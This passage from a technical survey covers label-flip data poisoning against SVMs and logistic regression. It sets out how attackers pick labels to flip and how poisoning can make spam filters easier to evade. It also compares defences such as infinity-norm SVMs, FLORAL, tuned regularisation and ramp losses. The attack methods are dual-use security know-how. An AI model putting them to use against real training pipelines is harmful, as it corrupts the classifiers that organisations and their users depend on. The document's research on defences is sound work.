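All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the training data, the learning method and its settings. Xiao and colleagues made this assumption to find the worst case, and left the study of attackers who know less to later work. The assumption may not be necessary. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2017 that a label-flip attack can work against SVMs and logistic regression without access to the model. An attacker who can collect similar data can also train a substitute classifier and use it to choose which labels to flip.

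The 2015 study also treats every flip as equally easy and equally risky for the attacker. In practice, a spammer can mislabel only the messages their own accounts receive, and an obviously legitimate message marked as spam is more likely to be noticed than an ambiguous one. The most harmful flips against a linear SVM may therefore be the easiest to notice.

The training sets are small partly because the attacks take so much computation. In *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues used at most 1,500 training points because the attacks took too long on larger sets. Alfa-tilt can be run on larger sets because it needs only one round of training per attempt. In *Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination* (2017), Demontis, Biggio and colleagues ran it on about 10,000 training documents.

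### The kernel correction

Some researchers accept that deliberately chosen label flips are dangerous but argue that a better SVM can resist them. Biggio and colleagues proposed the first such defence in their 2011 paper. The defence is meant to stop the boundary from depending too heavily on a few training points, since an attacker could exploit that dependence by flipping those points' labels.

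The dual form of an SVM uses the quantity yᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) for every pair of training points. The correction replaces this quantity with its expected value, on the assumption that each label may have flipped independently with probability η. For two different points, the expected value is (1 − 2η)² times the original, or 0.64 times at η = 0.1. When a point is paired with itself, the quantity does not change, because the label is multiplied by itself and any flip cancels.

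This adds a penalty that grows with the square of each α, so training tends to produce many moderate α values rather than a few large ones. As η approaches one half, the terms that compare different points shrink to zero. At that limit, if the classes are balanced and the input vectors have equal length, every α is the same and the SVM becomes the mean classifier.

The correction assumes independent random flips, which a deliberate attacker has no reason to produce. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert found that the corrected SVM resisted random flips but "still greatly suffers from ALFA".

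### The infinity-norm SVM

Demontis and colleagues took the idea of spreading influence further. Their classifier gives x the score Σ αᵢ(xᵢ·x) + b, or the same expression with a kernel in place of the product. It chooses α and b to minimise

max |αᵢ| + C Σ max(0, 1 − mᵢ)

The first term is the infinity norm of α, the size of its largest entry. Only the largest entry affects this term, so the learner can raise all the smaller ones to the same size without increasing it. Training this classifier is a linear programming problem, for which fast methods exist.

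Demontis and colleagues justify penalising the infinity norm of the weights with a theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor. The theorem shows that training an SVM against bounded changes to its inputs is equivalent to adding a penalty on the weights, measured in the dual of the norm that bounds the changes. An attacker who flips a few labels makes large changes at a few training points, which suggests measuring the changes by their sum. The dual of that norm is the infinity norm. This is an analogy, because the theorem applies to changes to inputs, not to labels.

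To illustrate the defence, they drew 60 training points from two round classes in two dimensions, flipped 18 labels with alfa-tilt and measured standard error on 40 test points.

| Classifier | No flips | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 3% | 60% |
| Kernel correction | 5% | 48% |
| Least-squares SVM | 3% | 38% |
| Infinity-norm SVM | 3% | 15% |

The differences are large but come from a single small example. The classifiers also used different values of C, 1 for the first two and 0.01 for the others. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a weaker emphasis on fitting the labels, though C does not mean exactly the same thing in each method.

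Demontis and colleagues also ran experiments on six standard datasets, with four values of C, and on a collection of about 17,000 PDF files. The PDF classifier had to detect malware from 736 features, which counted how often each file called particular JavaScript functions. Under the alfa-tilt attack, the infinity-norm SVM had the highest accuracy on the PDF data and was more resistant than the alternatives on the six datasets. The comparison with the kernel correction is less certain. The correction's strength depends on η(1 − η), which cannot exceed 0.25, but one of the two settings for these experiments appears as 0.5, which may be a misprint.

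Spreading influence evenly is a limited defence. If all the α values have the same size and their signs match the training labels, a linear classifier of this kind is the mean classifier. The earlier calculation shows that flipping chosen labels can still tilt the mean classifier and, if the classes overlap enough, reverse it with less than a quarter of the labels flipped.

### Training against simulated flips

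FLORAL, a method Bal and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains an SVM while a simulated attacker keeps changing the labels. In each round, the attacker lists the training points with the largest α values and flips the labels of a random half of them. The learner then takes one step towards a better classifier for the altered labels and adjusts the α values so that they satisfy the SVM's constraints again. The attacker uses the updated α values to choose which labels to flip next.

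This process may also repair labels that were wrong from the start. A training point whose label differs from those of its neighbours tends to have a large α, so the simulated attacker is likely to select it and flip its label, which corrects the label if it was wrong. Bal and colleagues report that FLORAL neutralised 25 to 35% of the wrong labels in this way.

Bal and colleagues used SVMs with curved boundaries in their experiments. One dataset, called Moon, has 2,000 points in two dimensions. To create the attack, they trained a linear classifier on the correct labels and flipped the labels of points far from its boundary. The table gives the standard error at the end of training for one setting of the SVM, averaged over five runs.

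| Labels flipped | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | Kernel correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 10.0% | 13.2% |
| 15% | 8.3% | 17.7% | 17.1% |
| 20% | 13.5% | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| 25% | 23.2% | 28.3% | 30.7% |

FLORAL clearly helps when 15% or 20% of labels are flipped, but makes little difference at 10%. The flips came from a fixed linear classifier, so the attacker did not adapt to FLORAL. One who did might do more harm. Bal and colleagues also tested the attacks alfa, alfa-tilt and the one from *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018), and report that FLORAL was again more accurate than the alternatives.

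The gain was much smaller on film reviews. Bal and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa to turn each review into 768 numbers and trained the SVMs on those. With 40% of the labels wrong, FLORAL had a standard error of 13.6%, compared with 14.2% for an ordinary SVM and 22.8% for RoBERTa's own classifier. Most of FLORAL's improvement over RoBERTa's classifier therefore came from using an SVM.

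It is unclear how well FLORAL would protect a linear SVM. Its simulated attacker flips the labels of points with large α values, which lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Against a linear SVM, the most harmful flips are often far from the boundary, where α is zero before the attack, and alfa-tilt is designed to favour such points. FLORAL would then train the classifier against a different attack from the one it is likely to face.

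Other defences look for suspicious labels. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* relabels training points according to their nearest neighbours, and reports that this mitigates the attack it proposes against linear classifiers. Weerasinghe and colleagues give a point less weight if the distances to its neighbours in each class are more typical of a flipped point than of a clean one. Their method reduced standard error by 10% on average, but it requires knowing beforehand what flipped points look like, for instance from a simulated attack. Both defences are particularly suited to distant flips, because a wrong label deep inside the other class stands out from its neighbours.

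### Evasion after a label-flip attack

No published experiment appears to have measured how a label-flip attack changes the distance from test inputs to the boundary. The "robust accuracy" that Bal and colleagues report is accuracy on unaltered inputs after training on wrong labels. Demontis and colleagues proposed the trade-off between resistance to label flips and resistance to evasion as a topic for future work. Members of the same group studied evasion separately, for example in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017), which focused on attacks that alter inputs to linear classifiers.

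Of the four attacks, alfa-tilt is the most likely to make evasion easier. Xiao and colleagues used tilt as a substitute for standard error, but a tilt can raise robust error long before it noticeably raises standard error. An attack that seems weak in their experiments could therefore be useful to a spammer who plans to alter messages later.

A defence against label flips could also make evasion easier or harder. To resist attackers who change only a few features, the group limited the largest feature weight, which forces them to change more. The infinity-norm SVM limits the largest α instead. Because w is a weighted sum of the training inputs, α values of similar size can still produce very uneven feature weights, for example when one word is common in spam and rare in legitimate mail. The classifier would then resist chosen label flips, but a spammer could get past it by changing how often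 that word occurs.

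## The view that regularisation protects against both

SVM software penalises the size of the weight vector w by default, and many people expect this penalty to help with both wrong labels and evasion. For an SVM, adding the penalty is mathematically equivalent to training against shifted inputs, which should make evasion harder. A strong penalty also caps the influence of each training example, including the mislabelled ones. The main objection is that the equivalence assumes every training label is correct.

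### A penalty as a worst-case attack

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider an SVM that has no penalty but faces an adversary during training. The adversary has a total budget c, divides it among the training inputs in any way, and shifts them so as to raise the total hinge loss as much as possible. The learner picks the w and b for which this worst case is least bad. Xu and colleagues prove that if no boundary fits all the training labels, the learner's problem is equivalent to minimising

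c‖w‖′ + Σ max(0, 1 − mᵢ)

where ‖w‖′ is the dual of the norm that measures the shifts.

The proof compares the two objectives at a fixed w and b. A shift of size s changes a score by at most s‖w‖′, and the hinge loss never changes faster than the score. Together, the shifts can therefore add at most c‖w‖′ to the total loss. Because no boundary fits all the labels, every classifier disagrees with at least one training label. That point is already on the sloped part of the hinge loss, so the adversary can add exactly c‖w‖′ by using the whole budget to push it further in the wrong direction. The two objectives are therefore equal for every w and b and have the same minimum.

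The usual SVM penalises the squared Euclidean length of w, but this changes only the scale of the penalty. Setting the gradients equal shows that the penalty above, with c = ‖w‖/C, gives the same boundary as an SVM with parameter C. Suppose the toy filter, whose w has length 5, came from an SVM with C = 0.1 and 1,000 training messages that no boundary fits exactly. The filter is then the best response to an adversary with a total budget of 50, or 0.05 per message.

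An evasion attacker can change each test input by up to ε, rather than sharing one budget among all inputs. The penalty still gives some guarantee against this. With c = nε, the penalised objective divided by n is at least the share of training points that the classifier gets wrong, or that an attacker could make it get wrong, within the budget ε. For the toy filter, ε is 0.05 and the penalty alone contributes 0.05 · 5 = 0.25, so this upper bound can't fall below 25% of the training messages, even if the true share is far smaller. The errors are also measured against the training labels, which may themselves be wrong.

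Adversarial training gives every training point its own budget, so the loss of each point becomes max(0, 1 − mᵢ + ε‖w‖′). Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too pessimistic as a model of disturbances in the training data, because they let the adversary disturb every point at once. In evasion, however, that is the actual threat. For a linear SVM, comparing the conditions for a minimum shows that adversarial training produces the same boundary as a penalised SVM with c = εA, where A is the number of training points whose loss is above zero under attack. Points exactly at the corner of the hinge count as fractions.

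Adversarial training of a linear SVM therefore sets the penalty strength, and wrong labels raise it. A mislabelled point that the classifier doesn't fit always counts towards A. If 100 of 1,000 training points are like this, c is at least 100ε, however far the other points are from the boundary.

### Which attacks the penalty covers

The dual norm in the theorem determines which attack a penalty guards against. The next table shows the two classifiers from the discussion of norms, one with a single weight of 1 and the other with 10,000 weights of 0.01.

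| Limit on the attacker | Matching penalty | One weight of 1 | 10,000 weights of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of the change | Euclidean length of w | 1 | 1 |
| Largest change to any one feature | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 100 |
| Sum of absolute changes | Largest absolute weight | 1 | 0.01 |

The ordinary Euclidean penalty is the same for the two classifiers. To guard against an attacker who can change every feature, the learner should penalise the sum of absolute weights, which tends to leave many weights at exactly zero. Against a spammer who can change only a few words, it should instead penalise the largest weight, which spreads weight over many words.

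A mismatched penalty still gives some protection, but it can be very weak. A change of ε to each of d features has Euclidean length ε√d. With 10,000 features, protection against changes of Euclidean length 1 therefore guarantees protection only against changes of 0.01 per feature.

Xu and colleagues recommend choosing the norm by looking at how the data vary. They suggest, for example, splitting the training set in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and measuring the size and direction of the disturbance. This would suit natural variation, but it gives little information about a spammer's changes, which need not resemble the differences between ordinary messages.

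### When the adversary can also flip labels

In the theorem, the adversary can move a training input but can't change its label. If someone has labelled a spam message as legitimate, training against shifts pushes the classifier to label slightly shifted versions of that message as legitimate too. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) makes this objection precise by letting the adversary change labels as well as inputs. Moving an input counts as the distance moved, flipping a label counts as κ, and the total can average at most ρ per training example. The adversary may also split an example's weight in the training set and move or relabel only part of it.

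They prove that the learner can find the best response by solving a convex programme. In the notation used here, with the logistic loss and no b, it is to minimise

ρt + (1/n) Σ sᵢ

over w, t and the sᵢ, subject to three conditions:

- loss(mᵢ) ≤ sᵢ for every example
- loss(−mᵢ) − κt ≤ sᵢ for every example
- ‖w‖′ ≤ t

The variable t is the price of the adversary's budget, meaning the loss that one more unit of it would add. The second condition covers label flips. For the logistic loss, a flip adds exactly m, so the programme amounts to minimising

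ρt + (1/n) Σ [loss(mᵢ) + max(0, mᵢ − κt)]

The last term is an extra penalty on examples whose scores agree very strongly with their training labels. When t equals ‖w‖′, it applies to correctly classified points more than κ from the boundary. The adversary does more damage by flipping the labels of these points than by moving inputs. For the toy message, which has a score of 7 and a w of length 5, flipping the label adds 7 to the loss. If κ is 1, moving inputs by an equivalent amount adds at most 5. If κ is 2, it adds up to 10, so the adversary leaves the label alone. The farthest-first attack, which worked well against linear SVMs, also targeted distant points.

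Assigning an infinite distance to label flips removes the second condition, and the programme reduces to logistic regression with the usual penalty, ρ‖w‖′. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues conclude that this penalty reflects a belief that the labels are exact, a belief they call "not tenable in most applications".

At the other extreme, suppose κ = 0, so that the adversary can flip labels without limit. Each example then contributes the larger of loss(m) and loss(−m). This is smallest when m = 0, so the solution is w = 0, and the classifier learns nothing. The same happens whenever κ is at most 2ρ, because the adversary can then flip half the weight of every example, which leaves no information in the labels. Distrusting the labels is therefore useful only when κ is greater than 2ρ.

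Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compared κ = 1 with the ordinary penalty and with no penalty on six classification problems. They measured the size of an input change as the sum of the absolute changes to its features, so the ordinary penalty is on the largest weight. The table gives the standard error, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

| Problem | No penalty | Ordinary penalty (κ = ∞) | κ = 1 |
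|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 15.2% | 13.9% | 13.0% |
| Thoracic surgery | 17.3% | 16.9% | 16.2% |
| Breast cancer | 5.6% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 6.3% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Digits 5 and 6 | 5.1% | 4.3% | 3.3% |

Allowing for flips helped every time, by 0.3 to 1 percentage points. The average loss on the worst-handled test points fell by 4% to 43%, which makes sense for a method that discourages extreme scores.

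The later paper *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) compared κ values of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and infinity. The experiment trained linear SVMs on 500 images of two similar digits and tested them on about 12,000 others. The size of a change to an image was the largest change to any pixel. κ = 0.25 gave the lowest standard error at every ρ tested, and error rose noticeably with either more or less trust in the labels. With κ = 0.25, accuracy was also less sensitive to ρ than with the ordinary penalty, which makes ρ easier to choose.

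With curved boundaries and all settings chosen by cross-validation, the benefit of allowing for label flips depended on the kernel. For the digits 3 and 8, it cut the error from 4.8% to 3.0% with a polynomial kernel, but only from 3.0% to 2.8% with a Gaussian one.

Neither paper added wrong labels to the training data or altered test inputs. The experiments show that a finite κ can improve ordinary accuracy on standard datasets. They don't show that the ordinary penalty fails when many labels are wrong, or that a finite κ makes evasion harder.

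In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) give a reason not to judge such methods by average performance alone. They study worst-case optimisation in general and show that, for small budgets, its penalty measures how fast the expected loss can rise as the data depart from the assumed distribution. They expect any improvement in average loss on new data to be small, and recommend plotting average loss against this sensitivity before choosing the budget. For the programme above, the sensitivity is the larger of ‖w‖′ and the greatest mᵢ/κ. A learner with a finite κ can therefore be sensitive to a single distant example, and the ordinary penalty does not measure that sensitivity.

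### How a strong penalty limits wrong labels

Defenders of the ordinary penalty can reply that it restrains wrong labels anyway, even though the theorem doesn't mention them. In an SVM, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ and no α can exceed C. Lowering C shrinks w, and eventually every m is below 1. At that point every α equals C, so the weight vector is

w = C Σ yᵢxᵢ

Without b, the SVM is now exactly the mean classifier. Logistic regression only approaches it as w shrinks, because its weight vector satisfies w = C Σ σ(−mᵢ)yᵢxᵢ, where σ is the logistic function, and every σ(−mᵢ) approaches one half.

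In the example with 100 training points, 100,000 features and ten wrong labels, the hard-margin SVM gives the mislabelled points the largest α values, about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ each. A cap below that value therefore limits those points first. The table uses the same approximations as before, and its last row is the hard-margin SVM.

| C | Tilt | Distance from the class centre | Mislabelled training points given their wrong label |
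|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ or less | 21.6° | 93 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 25° | 91 | 0 of 10 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 38° | 78 | 0 of 10 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 56° | 57 | 10 of 10 |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ or more | 69.2° | 36 | 10 of 10 |

The strongest penalty brings the distance nearly back to 95, its value with clean labels. It also has no drawback in this example, because the classes are round and the mean is therefore the best direction to learn. With clean labels, the mean classifier and the hard-margin SVM have the same tilt, so the trade-off that Hao and Zhang found for ridge regression doesn't arise.

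The protection comes from the cap on α. Xu and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain the improvement, because it applies only when no boundary can fit all the labels, and here a boundary can fit all 100.

The useful values of C are easy to miss because they are tiny. This is because the inputs are long, with a squared length of about 110,000. A search from C = 0.001 to C = 1,000 would return the hard-margin SVM every time. Dividing every input by the typical length, about 332, would multiply the useful values by 110,000, to between about 0.1 and 2.

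The protection also has a limit, because lowering C stops helping once the SVM has become the mean classifier. Flipping one label moves w by at most 2C‖x‖, but from that point w itself also shrinks in proportion to C. In the example, one more flip then moves w by about 8% of its length, however small C is.

### What a strong penalty costs

The mean classifier does badly when the difference between the class averages is a poor guide to the boundary. Suppose two equally common classes have centres at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The first feature has a spread of 1 around the centre and the second a spread of 10, so the second is nearly useless. The best linear classifier gives it almost no weight and has a standard error of 2.2%. The mean classifier weights both features equally and has a standard error of 34.5%. For a Euclidean budget of 1, its robust error is also higher, at 40% compared with 15%.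 The labels are all correct, so the extra error comes entirely from too strong a penalty.

Rescaling the features can remove much of this extra error. Dividing each feature by its overall standard deviation lowers the mean classifier's standard error to 2.9%. Xu and colleagues interpret rescaling as an assumption that disturbances are larger in features that vary more. This is often reasonable for natural variation, but for evasion it means the penalty now guards against an attacker who can change the second feature more than the first, which may not describe the real attacker. Rescaling also can't correct for strong correlations between features.

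Leaving b unpenalised causes a second problem. The theorem gives some support for doing so, since shifting the inputs produces a penalty on w alone. But as a strong penalty shrinks w, the score of every input approaches b, which depends on how many training examples have each label. In logistic regression, b approaches ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of training examples labelled +1. In an SVM, it approaches +1 or −1, whichever label is more common. The boundary then moves so far away that the classifier gives nearly every input the same label.

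Errors concentrated in one class can cause this even if the classes are equally common. Take two round classes with ‖μ‖ = 2 and a spread of 1, and suppose users label 10% of the spam as legitimate and make no other mistakes. Then p = 0.45 and b approaches −0.20. With unlimited data and λ = 16, logistic regression still learns the right direction, but the scores are so small that b outweighs them. The filter misses about 97% of unaltered spam, compared with 2.3% when all labels are correct.

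Adding a constant feature, so that the penalty also applies to b, reduces the share of missed spam to 2.6%. This works because the best b happens to be zero. If it were far from zero, penalising it would push the boundary to the wrong place. The engineers could set b separately after training, using a small set of correctly labelled messages.

### Choosing C from noisy labels

Since both extremes of C can do harm, the learner has to pick a value in between, usually by cross-validation. The learner trains on part of the data and counts errors on the rest, whose labels may also be wrong. Under uniform noise, these counts still rank the classifiers correctly on average, because of the 0–1 identity, but the comparison is less precise.

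A more serious problem is that cross-validation normally measures standard error. In the 100,000-feature example, the standard error is practically zero for every value of C in the table. If 10% of the validation labels were wrong, each classifier would disagree with about 10% of the labels, so cross-validation would not favour the boundary at 93 over the one at 36. The learner could instead use the distance formula to count validation points that are misclassified or lie within a chosen attack budget of the boundary. With a budget of 50, this would include about 10% of the points for C = 10⁻⁶ and 100% for the hard-margin SVM.

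If an attacker has corrupted the data, the validation labels can give a misleading estimate even of standard error. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, point out that cross-validation splits a single dataset, so the attacker's examples end up in both the training and validation parts. They propose choosing the penalty using a small, separate set of trusted examples.

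A 2015 study of feature selection found that penalised linear classifiers were very vulnerable to corrupted training data, but it kept the penalty strength fixed as the attack grew. In response, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this makes regularisation look worse than it is, because a learner with trusted data would increase the penalty as the attack got stronger.

In a small example of this effect, logistic regression was trained on 32 points from two classes and one corrupted point, placed to do the most harm. The corrupted point turned the boundary substantially when there was no penalty, but hardly moved it when the penalty was strong. The best penalty strength, judged on 64 trusted points, was much higher when the corrupted point lay where it could do the most damage.

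Their main experiments with logistic regression used three pairs of image classes.

| Images | Features | Training points | Trusted points | Test points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 and 8 | 784 | 5,000 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Trousers and pullovers | 784 | 5,000 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Aeroplanes and frogs | 3,072 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

The attacker replaced up to 1,750 training points, or 35%, in steps of 350. Each replacement began as a copy of a real training point with its label flipped. The attacker then altered its features to do as much harm as possible, which makes this attack more powerful than one that only flips labels. The attacker also knew the trusted points and how the learner would use them to set the penalty.

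Standard error rose steeply as the attack grew when there was no penalty or when the penalty was tuned on clean data. A very strong fixed penalty kept the rise moderate but made the classifier less accurate when there was no attack, especially on the aeroplanes and frogs. Choosing the penalty's strength on the trusted points avoided most of this trade-off. The classifier then did about as well as an unpenalised one when there was no attack, and about as well as one with the strong fixed penalty under a heavy attack. The chosen strength rose with the number of corrupted points and then levelled off. Penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values worked about as well as the Euclidean penalty.

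In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues had found the same pattern on pictures of dogs and fish, using features from a neural network. They advise organisations that train on untrusted data to readjust the penalty regularly.

In the 2023 experiments with a learned penalty, a larger trusted set raised standard error on the digits and the clothing but lowered it on the aeroplanes and frogs. The error probably rose because the attacker could also see the trusted set, and a larger one helped the attacker find corrupted points that also did harm on new data. A real attacker would probably not have this access, so a larger trusted set may be more useful in practice. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also cite work by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang suggesting that a stronger penalty can sometimes make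 corrupted points harder to detect as outliers.

None of these experiments altered the test inputs, but one measurement is relevant to tilt. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared the features with the largest weights before and after the attack, for example the top 20, 40 and 80 pixels for the digits. The overlap shrank as the number of corrupted points grew, and it shrank more without a penalty. When different features have the largest weights, the direction of w has changed, so the penalty probably reduced the tilt as well as the standard error. Computing the distance from each test image to the boundary would have shown whether the penalty also made evasion harder.

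## The view that the loss function should change

A strong penalty limits the influence of every training example, whether its label is right or wrong. Some researchers would rather limit the influence of only the examples whose labels look wrong. They attribute the harm to the hinge and logistic losses, which grow without bound as a point gets further from the boundary on the wrong side for its label.

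### Why a confidently wrong label keeps pulling

During training, each example's effect on w is proportional to the slope of its loss times its input. With either loss, the toy spam message with a score of 7 has little or no effect when it is labelled correctly, but has at or near the largest effect its input allows when it is mislabelled as legitimate.

Correctly labelled messages far from the boundary can't balance this pull, because they exert almost none. The boundary has to move until enough correctly labelled points lie close to it to balance the pull. This shortens the distance an evasion attacker has to cover.

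The ramp loss removes the pull by putting a ceiling on the loss:

- 1 if m is at most 0
- 1 − m if m lies between 0 and 1
- 0 if m is at least 1

The mislabelled message now costs 1 instead of 8, and it exerts no pull because the loss is flat there.

### From shifted inputs to the ramp loss

Researchers had long used the ramp loss to resist outliers. Ho-Nguyen and Wright showed that it also follows from a model of attacks on inputs. Their adversary may shift the inputs by an average of at most ε per point but can't change labels. It tries to raise the share of points that the classifier gets wrong, so it gains nothing by pushing an already misclassified point further in the wrong direction. In Xu and colleagues' theorem, the adversary tries to raise the total hinge loss, and pushing such a point does raise it.

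The attacker's best strategy is to start with the correctly classified points nearest the boundary, since moving a point at distance d across it uses d of the budget. Suppose there are ten points. One is already misclassified, two are correctly classified at distances 0.5 and 1, and the rest are at least 2 away. With ε = 0.15, the total budget is 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, which is just enough to move the points at 0.5 and 1 across. Three of the ten points are then misclassified, so the worst-case error is 30%.

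In general, the worst-case error equals the smallest value, over all t > 0, of

εt + (1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − tdᵢ)

For any choice of t, the share of points misclassified is at most the expression above. If a point ends up misclassified, it has moved at least dᵢ, so max(0, 1 − tdᵢ) plus t times the distance moved is at least 1. For every other point the same sum is at least 0. Averaging over all the points gives the bound. By linear programming duality, the t that minimises the expression makes it equal to the worst-case share. In the example, any t from 0.5 to 1 gives 30%.

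The distance dᵢ is max(0, mᵢ)/‖w‖′. Since rescaling w and b leaves the boundary in place, the learner can make ‖w‖′ equal to t. Then tdᵢ is simply max(0, mᵢ), and the problem becomes to minimise

ε‖w‖′ + (1/n) Σ ramp(mᵢ)

This single objective addresses both harms. Like the penalised hinge loss, it is an upper bound on robust error for the training points, measured against their training labels. The ceiling on the loss limits the effect of outlying labels, but it exists because the objective counts errors, and the model still treats the labels as exact.

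### When the learner can fit every label

The ramp loss doesn't always stop a classifier from fitting wrong labels. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that for a small enough ε, the ramp-loss solution makes as few errors on the training labels as possible. Of the boundaries with that few errors, it is the one farthest from its nearest correctly classified point. If a boundary can fit every label, the solution is therefore the hard-margin SVM, which fits the wrong labels too.

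In the earlier example with 100 training points, 100,000 features and ten wrong labels, fitting all the labels requires a w of length 0.0205. Ignoring the ten wrong ones reduces the length to 0.0095 but adds 0.1 to the average loss. Under the same approximations as before, ignoring them gives a lower objective once ε exceeds about 9, and the boundary's distance from the class centre then jumps from 36 to 95. An ordinary SVM with a strong penalty already reached 93, so in this example the strength of the penalty matters far more than the choice of loss.

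### The experiments with flipped labels

Ho-Nguyen and Wright compared the ramp and hinge losses on artificial data with ten features and 10,000 training points. The inputs came from one of three distributions centred at zero: a round normal distribution, a stretched one and a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often. The sign of the first feature determined the correct label.

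To corrupt the data, they picked 10%, 20% or 30% of the points at random and altered the positive ones among them, so about 5%, 10% or 15% of all points changed. They gave each altered point a negative label and raised its first feature from x₁ to 2x₁ + 1, which moved it further from the boundary. They trained with the same penalty and slightly smoothed versions of both losses, repeated the experiment on 20 datasets for each distribution, and tested on 100,000 unaltered points.

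Standard error rose sharply under the hinge loss and much less under the ramp loss. The paper also measured distances to the boundary, which few studies of wrong labels do. For each share of the test points, it averaged the distances of that share lying nearest the boundary, counting misclassified points as zero. The ramp loss did at least as well as the hinge loss at every share, and its advantage grew with the number of altered points.

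They published these results as graphs, but for the round distribution we can calculate the classifier each loss would produce from unlimited data. The table uses their penalty and adds a Euclidean attack budget of 0.5.

| Points altered | Hinge, standard error | Hinge, robust error | Ramp, standard error | Ramp, robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.6% | 0% | 12.6% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 12.5% | 1.3% | 12.6% |
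| 10% | 12% | 18% | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| 15% | 29% | 33% | 4.1% | 12.5% |

The ramp loss clearly helps, but the test favours it. All the wrong labels are in one class and lie far from the boundary, where they have no influence under the ramp loss. For the round distribution, the boundary also shifts without tilting, because the corruption affects the other nine features symmetrically. Ho-Nguyen and Wright did not tune the penalty separately for each loss or test an attacker who chooses flips with the ramp loss in mind.

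### Finding the minimum

The ceiling makes the objective non-convex, so a learner that improves w step by step could stop at a poor solution. Mixed-integer programming can find the best solution but becomes slow on large training sets. *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026) says that the ramp-loss SVM has no well-established dual form, and ordinary SVM software often relies on one.

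Ho-Nguyen and Wright found that the difficulty often disappears with enough data. They started the search from 20 random points on each of ten correctly labelled datasets and looked for the smallest training set size at which every search reached the same solution. For the round distribution, this took about 800 training examples with five features and 6,400 with 40. For the Laplace distribution with 40 features, it took 12,800.

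They also prove a theorem for unlimited data. It assumes that the distribution of inputs looks the same in every direction from zero, that a boundary through zero determines every label, and that b is zero. The objective then has only one stationary point, meaning a w at which the slope is zero in every direction. This w points in the correct direction, and a step-by-step search cannot settle at any other.

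The theorem assumes correct labels. For uniform label noise, Ho-Nguyen and Wright give only an informal argument, but a short calculation completes it. The expected loss of a point is

(1 − 2η) ramp(m) + η(1 + max(0, 1 − |m|))

For inputs of this kind, the average of the second term depends on the length of w but not its direction, so the noise doesn't change the best direction. But this isn't a reason to prefer the ramp loss, because minimising the hinge or logistic loss also gives the right direction when the inputs are this symmetric.

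### The unhinged loss

A loss without a ceiling can also restore the balance between right and wrong labels. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proposes the unhinged loss, 1 − m, which is the hinge loss without the flat part. It still grows without limit for wrong labels, but it also keeps falling as m rises, so correctly labelled points far from the boundary continue to influence the classifier. With uniform noise, the right labels outnumber the wrong ones, and the loss has the same slope for both.

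Minimising the unhinged loss with the usual penalty and no bias term b gives the mean classifier, which tolerates uniform label noise. An SVM with a strong penalty arrives at the same classifier, so van Rooyen and colleagues conclude that a strong penalty makes most standard learners tolerate uniform label noise. This makes a new loss less necessary.

The unhinged loss also shares the mean classifier's weaknesses. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) notes that some noise-tolerant methods are inaccurate even on clean data.

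### Modelling the errors

Logistic regression predicts the probability of each label, so it can account for the chance that a label is wrong. In a model that Bootkrajang and Kabán published in 2012, each true label flips with a probability that depends only on its class. If both flip probabilities are 5%, the toy message has about a 5% chance of carrying the label "legitimate", however spammy it looks. Its loss falls from 7 to about 3, and cannot exceed −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0.

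*Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters* (Tibshirani, 2013) fits this model by alternating between estimating how likely each label is to be wrong and refitting w and the two flip probabilities using those estimates. The learner drops the flip probabilities when classifying new inputs.

Tibshirani's own method gives every training example a separate shift γ, which training adds to the example's score. The objective includes a penalty of τ|γ| for each shift, where τ is a setting, so most shifts stay at zero. Training increases the size of a shift only while this lowers the example's loss by more than τ per unit. This caps the slope of the logistic loss at τ. The loss is still unbounded, but the objective stays convex, unlike that of the flip-probability model.

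The next table compares the pull of an example under each loss, with flip probabilities of 5% and τ = 0.1.

| Loss | Slope at m = 7 | m = 0.5 | m = −0.5 | m = −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | 0.001 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.999 |
| Ramp | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unhinged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip probabilities | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Shifts | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

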